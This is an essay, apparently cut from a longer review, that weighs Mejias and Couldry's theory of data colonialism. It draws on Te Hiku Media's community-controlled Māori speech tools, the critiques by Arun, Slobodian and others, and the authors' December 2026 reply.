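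Leoni and colleagues also describe a model that Te Hiku held back. It made fewer errors overall than its predecessor, but it no longer handled the local accent. Speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new model transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained it to write every "h" sound as an "h". The language specialists rejected the model, so the team added about 90 hours of speech with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

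This is the best evidence for working beyond the system, because it shows what community control changes in practice. A company that looked only at average performance would have released the earlier model, which worked worst for the people whose station had started the project.

To keep control of the data, Te Hiku uses a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) explains that outside developers must sign a binding agreement to use Te Hiku's language tools. They may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data or to build their own collections of Māori language. RNZ, the public broadcaster, also agreed to conditions when it opened its archive to Te Hiku in 2024. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku may reuse them only as agreed.

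But a contract binds only the people who sign it. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The licence therefore protects what Te Hiku holds but does not stop a company from gathering Māori speech elsewhere on the internet.

The other weakness is money. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, a seven-year project to build language tools, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. The funding began in 2020, so it is nearly over. In March, Te Ao Māori News' *Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as government defends position* (2026) reported that the agency that funds Māori broadcasting had considered cuts of 25 to 30 per cent, which would have reached tribal radio stations. Jones, who also chairs the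 national Māori radio network, argued that the Crown had a duty under its 1840 treaty with Māori to protect the language.

The network considered suing but dropped the idea in May, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Iwi radio drops threat of lawsuit as Budget decisions loom* (2026). The government's budget that month gave Māori broadcasting an extra $48 million over four years. The funding agency, Te Māngai Pāho (2026), welcomed the money but warned that pressures remained. It was still waiting to learn how the government would divide the funding.

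Te Hiku, the playbook's model of life beyond the system, depends partly on state grants and NVIDIA's software. This tends to support Mejias and Couldry's claim that people need all three levels at once, and it doesn't discredit Te Hiku. But "beyond" is a misleading word for a project that a budget decision could badly damage.

Large companies are also still working on Māori language tools. In 2026 Google Maps worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve its pronunciation of New Zealand place names, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). This partly answers Jones's complaint, in Scoop (2024), that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in making the global companies' tools. Many Māori speakers will presumably welcome the improvement, even though Google owns the map.

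### Other campaigns

Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of mostly immigrant food couriers in New York, organised for better conditions and a minimum wage. Mejias and Couldry told D'Alton in 2024 that the couriers had shown people could confront platforms, though not all their demands had taken effect.

Staff at technology companies such as Google and Meta opposed their employers' contracts with the Pentagon. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian writes that these protests panicked executives and helped push many of them to the political right. The protests evidently mattered to executives, but armed forces have since begun using AI targeting tools such as the Maven Smart System.

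Indigenous data sovereignty has made practical gains with little legal backing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kukutai reports, Māori tribes used their own data platform to see vaccination rates and direct outreach to particular neighbourhoods. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reported in November on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who wants Māori to keep control of their data. Like Mejias and Couldry, she compares today's AI systems with the Doctrine of Discovery.

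### Is the book too hopeful about law?

Arun writes that most of the book's references to law concern data protection or lawsuits that help workers assert their rights. But law also made the colonial seizure of land possible and upheld slavery by treating some people as property. Technology companies' lobbying now extends to international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Arun likes the book's suggestions for local activism but expects local movements to struggle unless they form alliances across borders. Otherwise, a product such as facial recognition, or a practice such as classifying employees as contractors, can spread elsewhere.

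Mejias and Couldry are less naive about regulation than this might suggest, since they doubt that European law is strong enough. But Arun's point is that some law works very well for the companies. None of the reforms in the Truthout essay directly addresses the contract and trade secret rules that Arun criticises. Reforms to those rules would be easy to add to the list and would improve it. Te Hiku complicates Arun's argument a little. The small broadcaster guards its recordings with a licence, which is a contract and so relies on the same body of law that lets platforms lock up data.

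In their playbook, Mejias and Couldry address the problem of borders in principle by calling for a global movement of solidarity, and Tierra Común already has members in several countries. Papa Reo is also meant to help other Indigenous communities build their own tools, as The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes, and Te Hiku has begun extending its work to Hawaiian. These efforts are useful for sharing ideas and software, but they are not yet an alliance that could stop a company from moving a banned practice to another country, so Arun's criticism stands.

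### States and workers

Slobodian's objection is about what comes after an empire. Historically, it was usually the nation-state, and in the 1970s governments in the Global South demanded control over telephone lines, undersea cables and news services as part of their independence. His title refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where Asian and African governments looked for a course of their own between the superpowers. A digital version of Bandung would need states that can exercise the sovereignty they formally have. He cites Brazil, which has promoted domestic data centres and took legal action when Elon Musk's platform X would not comply with its rules.

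He gives two reasons why critics of Big Tech seldom ask for this. First, the most successful example is China, which built its own technology industry behind a censored internet. Second, writers in Quijano's tradition expect a national elite to take over the system and leave its inequalities intact.

The second worry is serious for Mejias and Couldry, whose social quantification sector includes governments. A data centre in São Paulo can extract as much as one in Virginia. Even so, Slobodian has found a real gap. At the first level of the playbook, the state appears mainly as a regulator that citizens push to restrain companies, and hardly at all as a builder. Yet Te Hiku needed money to build, which the New Zealand government supplied.

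Slobodian's case for organised labour is less of a challenge to Mejias and Couldry, since their playbook already includes unions and workers' rights, but he gives labour a higher priority. He draws on the scholar Vili Lehdonvirta, who sees gig workers and software engineers starting to act as a class, and he prefers to talk about walkouts and strikes rather than empire. Engineers and couriers can withhold work that a company needs immediately, which gives them leverage that most users lack. Mejias and Couldry could accept this and keep their three levels of resistance, but they would have to say that some kinds of resistance matter more than others.

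## Reviews and the dispute over the word "colonialism", 2024–2026

Scholars were arguing about the word "colonialism" five years before *Data Grab* came out. Couldry and Mejias published their first article on data colonialism in a special issue of the journal *Television & New Media*. Segura and Waisbord wrote in the same issue that the term "unnecessarily muddles the analysis" (*Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, 2019). They study media movements in Latin America, where the theory has many of its supporters.

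The critics mainly objected that colonialism means taking land and people by force. They accepted that companies that collect data exploit people, but argued that no army or system of slavery backs these companies. They thought the comparison with the Requerimiento went too far for the same reason, because people under Spanish rule could not weigh up conversion as they could a company's terms.

Segura and Waisbord also doubted that companies want everyone's data. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of people in Latin America used the internet, and new connections went mostly to the better-off. They argued that a drive to extract data from the whole population would have brought the poor online. Unlike the United States and other Western countries, Latin American states had not spent half a century building huge systems of records on their citizens. Segura and Waisbord preferred narrower terms such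 as "data extractivism".

Couldry and Mejias replied in their 2021 survey of the field that China had built up intensive data collection in less than fifty years, and that American companies were already extending internet access in poorer countries, which makes collection possible. They were probably right, since many more Latin Americans are online now than in 2015. Selectiveness is a poor test of colonialism anyway, because European powers also concentrated on mines, ports and plantations and neglected places that promised no profit.

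Couldry and Mejias's answer on violence is less convincing. They argued that colonial methods always varied, and that legal and scientific methods replaced physical force as relations between colonisers and colonised developed. That still means force came first, whereas no comparable conquest preceded the collection of data. The old conquest could be counted as the first stage of data colonialism, but that works much better for Bolivia than for Sweden, and they insist that data colonialism can happen anywhere.

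Other critics worried that the concept covered too much. Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, had warned in 2017 that treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial makes people in former colonies look like mere victims. Calzati (2020) thought that applying one concept to the whole world was itself a colonising move. Couldry and Mejias answered that the industry promotes the same methods everywhere, so its opponents need a general account of them that doesn't assume the effects are the same everywhere. That is a good reason to have a general theory, but it applies equally to theories that don't mention colonialism.

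The dispute was still going on when *Data Grab* appeared. In the book chapter *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues (2024) disagreed about whether their field should adopt the concept.

### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. Mavrlja, in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, thought it accessible to activists and civil servants as well as academics, praised the playbook's practical advice and found no real fault. Ana Garcia-Arranz (2025), in the social science journal *Methaodos*, called the central thesis "both uncomfortable and unassailable", although other scholars had been disputing it since 2019. Garcia-Arranz works at the London School of Economics, as Couldry does, and the review doesn't discuss any of the published objections.

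The book's American publisher, the University of Chicago Press, quotes several more reviews. The reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine that helps academic libraries select books, thought the discussion "gives meaning to fears about artificial intelligence" and might guide policymakers. A reviewer in the *International Journal of Communication* praised the book's plain language and more than 500 citations, and noted, perhaps as praise, an "almost breathless sense of urgency". In the journal *Social Studies*, Ajnur Kaniža, a master's student in Sarajevo, found the book useful and well rounded. Publishers choose the kindest sentences, so these extracts are weak evidence of what the reviewers thought overall.

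The *Insight Turkey* review was more mixed. The reviewer admired the case studies and found the history well researched, but wrote that some readers may find the analogy with colonialism "stretched at times". Mejias and Couldry say that violence now takes symbolic and economic forms, but the reviewer doubted that this would satisfy everyone. The reviewer also asked what bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization might do to resist or regulate data colonialism.

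### Arun on classification and labour

Arun's review in *Lawfare* contains the most argument. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), which publicised the review, lists her as an affiliate and Couldry as a faculty associate, so she had an institutional link to him. She compares Mejias and Couldry to a friend who took her round the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and told her which of the handsome painted ships had carried slaves. She also supports their reading of Zuboff, who she says discusses colonialism only in terms of Britain's relationship with the United States.

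Arun's main objection, which also explains her dislike of the phrase "raw material", is that somebody has to choose the categories before there is any data to take. If a form offers two genders, for example, a person who fits neither will be recorded as something they are not, so the harm begins before any algorithm runs. Arun notes that Mejias and Couldry list "the classification of people into disadvantageous categories" among the harms but blame AI and its algorithms more than the data sets. She would have liked them to connect this with race science, which sorted people into those who could exploit and those who could be exploited.

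Classifying people would be a better colonial parallel than taking land. British officials in India counted people by caste and religion, and the categories mattered long after the census. The parallel also avoids the problem that copying data does not take it away from anyone, because a classification can hurt people who have lost nothing. Mejias and Couldry would have to change their definition, though, because it requires somebody to turn life into data for profit, and a government that misclassifies people for a welfare scheme may not be making a profit.

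Arun also objects that the industry extracts more than data. She mentions children who risk their lives mining cobalt in the Congo. She also draws on Kalindi Vora, who interviewed call centre workers and Indian computer engineers and argued that the global division of labour denies them stability and work they find meaningful. These workers depend on care at home, much of it work associated with women, which accounts of the data economy usually leave out. Arun acknowledges that the book covers exploited platform workers but argues that it should go further.

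Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) gives some idea of what a fuller account might look like. It draws on interviews with 38 people who do data work for AI, most of them in Venezuela, and follows one family of them. Including people such as cobalt miners, or a grandmother who minds a data worker's children, describes the AI industry better but makes the term "data colonialism" less exact, because no data is extracted from them in those roles. Arun elsewhere prefers "corporate imperialism", which covers both these people and those whose data is extracted.

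### How the word spread

By the time Slobodian wrote about the 2018 article, it had more than 2,000 citations on Google Scholar, and "empire" had become common in the titles of books about technology, such as the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025). In November 2026 the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* printed the telegraph story from *Data Grab* in Spanish, under the title *Colonialismo de datos* (2026).

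The best-known person to use the language is Pope Leo XIV, in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026. *"Magnifica humanitas" and the risk of the digital age* (Fides News Agency, 2026) quotes his statement that colonialism now "appropriates data, transforming personal lives into exploitable information" and his warning that the digital age could be "colonial in another form".

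Couldry and Mejias have since cited the Pope as describing the power of the AI industry. The passage in Fides is narrower and mainly concerns health records and genetic data from poor or fragile regions, which the Pope says outsiders often collect "under the pretext of aid, research or innovation". This is closer to what the scholar Mirca Madianou calls technocolonialism, which she studied in humanitarian work, than to a theory about all phone users.

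The term "digital colonialism" causes more confusion. The South African scholar Michael Kwet uses it for American companies' power over the Global South. Renata Ávila Pinto, who runs the Open Knowledge Foundation, told Green European Journal's *Digital Colonialism* (2026) that for her it has never meant North against South. She sees the richest one per cent against everyone else, and counts Europeans and North Americans among the colonised. She also expects less from regulation than Mejias and Couldry do. She compares it to wearing a helmet in a building about to collapse, and would rather people switched to smaller, locally run technology.

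Others want a different word altogether. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, proposes "digital imperialism".

### Slobodian's objections

Slobodian's essay in The Ideas Letter is a more serious challenge to the analogy than any of the reviews. He thinks the language of empire, with its attention to power, land and energy, improves on earlier criticism that described technology as mind control and users as pigeons in a psychologist's box. He also accepts that the word "empire" can rouse people against real injustices, such as a polluting data centre next door. But he argues that poor countries worried about the power of foreign companies long before the internet, and that calling this power an empire does little to explain it.

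Slobodian has four main objections to the comparison with colonialism. One is that people under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people whose data a company collects do not feel subordinated until somebody explains it to them. He says that saving the analogy would require the contested idea of internalised oppression, in which people come to accept their own subordination.

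Slobodian also thinks the literature on data colonialism draws too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. Empires kept their costs down by governing through local authorities and trading through compradors, local middlemen who found the goods the colonisers wanted. Mejias and Couldry do mention go-betweens, meaning indigenous interpreters, but Slobodian replies that colonialism worked by co-opting local people throughout, not just at first contact. Trade was unequal but went in both directions, and it connected places far outside the empire. The silver mine at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered largely because of Chinese demand for silver.

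The third objection is about pleasure. Colonial trade brought sugar, tea and coffee to workers in England and France, and phones bring their owners films, music and fewer trips to the shops. Slobodian asks, "What if people don't want to be liberated?" He thinks critics who call convenience a myth cannot explain why people keep using their phones.

Finally, many users are also owners. More than half of Americans hold shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and other funds, so they profit when those companies harvest their data. Slobodian finds it hard to think of a parallel in the history of empires. He suggests that people in rich countries should see themselves as "digital creoles", who are exploited but also benefit, and that doing so could be a first step towards claiming a share of the profits.

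"Creole" is not a good fit either. Slobodian takes the idea from Benedict Anderson's account of nationalism in Latin America, but Anderson's creoles were people of European descent born in the Americas and generally ranked above the indigenous population.

### The reply of December 2026

Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied on 1 December with *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, in the magazine *Public Seminar*. They reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. AI companies treat almost everything that artists, writers and musicians have made as available for training, and their data centres use a great deal of land and other natural resources. Couldry and Mejias think this is enough, at least on the face of it, to call the industry colonial.

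They are a little unfair to Slobodian. They quote him as saying that "capitalism is not dead, nor do we live in literal empires", as if all of it were aimed at people like them, but in the first half he is answering another critic, who had declared capitalism dead. Their summary, that he sees the AI industry as plain old capitalism, also leaves out much of his essay. He wants people to read more of the history of empire, and he objects to a version of it in which colonisers only plundered.

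The two sides hardly disagree about capitalism itself. Couldry and Mejias say that it remains the system that orders the world, and that they are tracing "the colonial continuities that have gotten us to this stage". Slobodian could probably accept most of that, but it is close to the weak version of their thesis, in which old colonial relations still shape the industry. The dispute is about the strong version, in which taking data is colonial in its own right. The two principles belong to this strong version.

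Couldry and Mejias also separate colonialism from empire, which they connect with political structures. This helps them answer the objection about visibility, because they are writing about robbery, which can happen without the victim noticing, rather than about being ruled, as Slobodian is. Generative AI has also made the robbery easier to see, since illustrators can recognize their own style in a machine's output without a scholar pointing it out.

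The drawback is that this definition is very broad and doesn't require anyone to govern anyone else. It would seem to cover fishing fleets that empty waters around the world and whose owners regard the sea as free to all. Couldry and Mejias might be happy to call those fleets colonial too, but most people think of a colony as a place that outsiders rule.

The objection about middlemen is easier to answer, and *Data Grab* partly answers it. According to Garcia-Arranz, its chapter on the "new colonial class" includes consultants, data agencies and governments. The last part of that chapter is titled "We the Consumers", and *Insight Turkey*'s reviewer says the book examines how users help keep extraction going. Slobodian's compradors would fit well in this chapter. A local firm that recruits data labellers for a foreign AI company, for example, looks much like a comprador.

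Mejias and Couldry do not deny that people enjoy convenience, but they ask whether it is "really a good bargain at the societal level". The question is reasonable, because something can suit each user and still be bad for society. Sugar was a real pleasure too, and that did not excuse the plantations. The comparison is weaker for phones, because the person who enjoys a phone is usually the one it tracks, whereas the tea drinkers of Manchester did not cut the cane for their sugar. It fits training data better, because a novelist whose books went into a model got nothing from the company in exchange.

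It is harder to say what the word "colonialism" explains that "extractivism" does not. The best candidate is the colonial mindset, which might explain why AI companies assumed they could take what they found online. But that assumption could also have a more recent source. Search engines had been copying the web for decades, and most website owners were glad of the visitors. Engineers who grew up with that could easily have concluded that anything online was there to be copied, even without a colonial mindset. Showing that this mindset played a part would require tracing its influence on the companies' own decisions.

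Slobodian's point about shares is the hardest for Couldry and Mejias to answer, because colonised peoples generally had no retirement savings invested in the companies that took their land. The objection is weaker than it looks, since the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares and most of the world's users own none. Couldry and Mejias can therefore still refer to an elite. But they also say that the new colony is wherever people live, and it is hard to describe an American with a good pension as a colonial subject. Ávila Pinto has the same problem, because the 99 per cent she calls colonised includes most of the people with those pensions.
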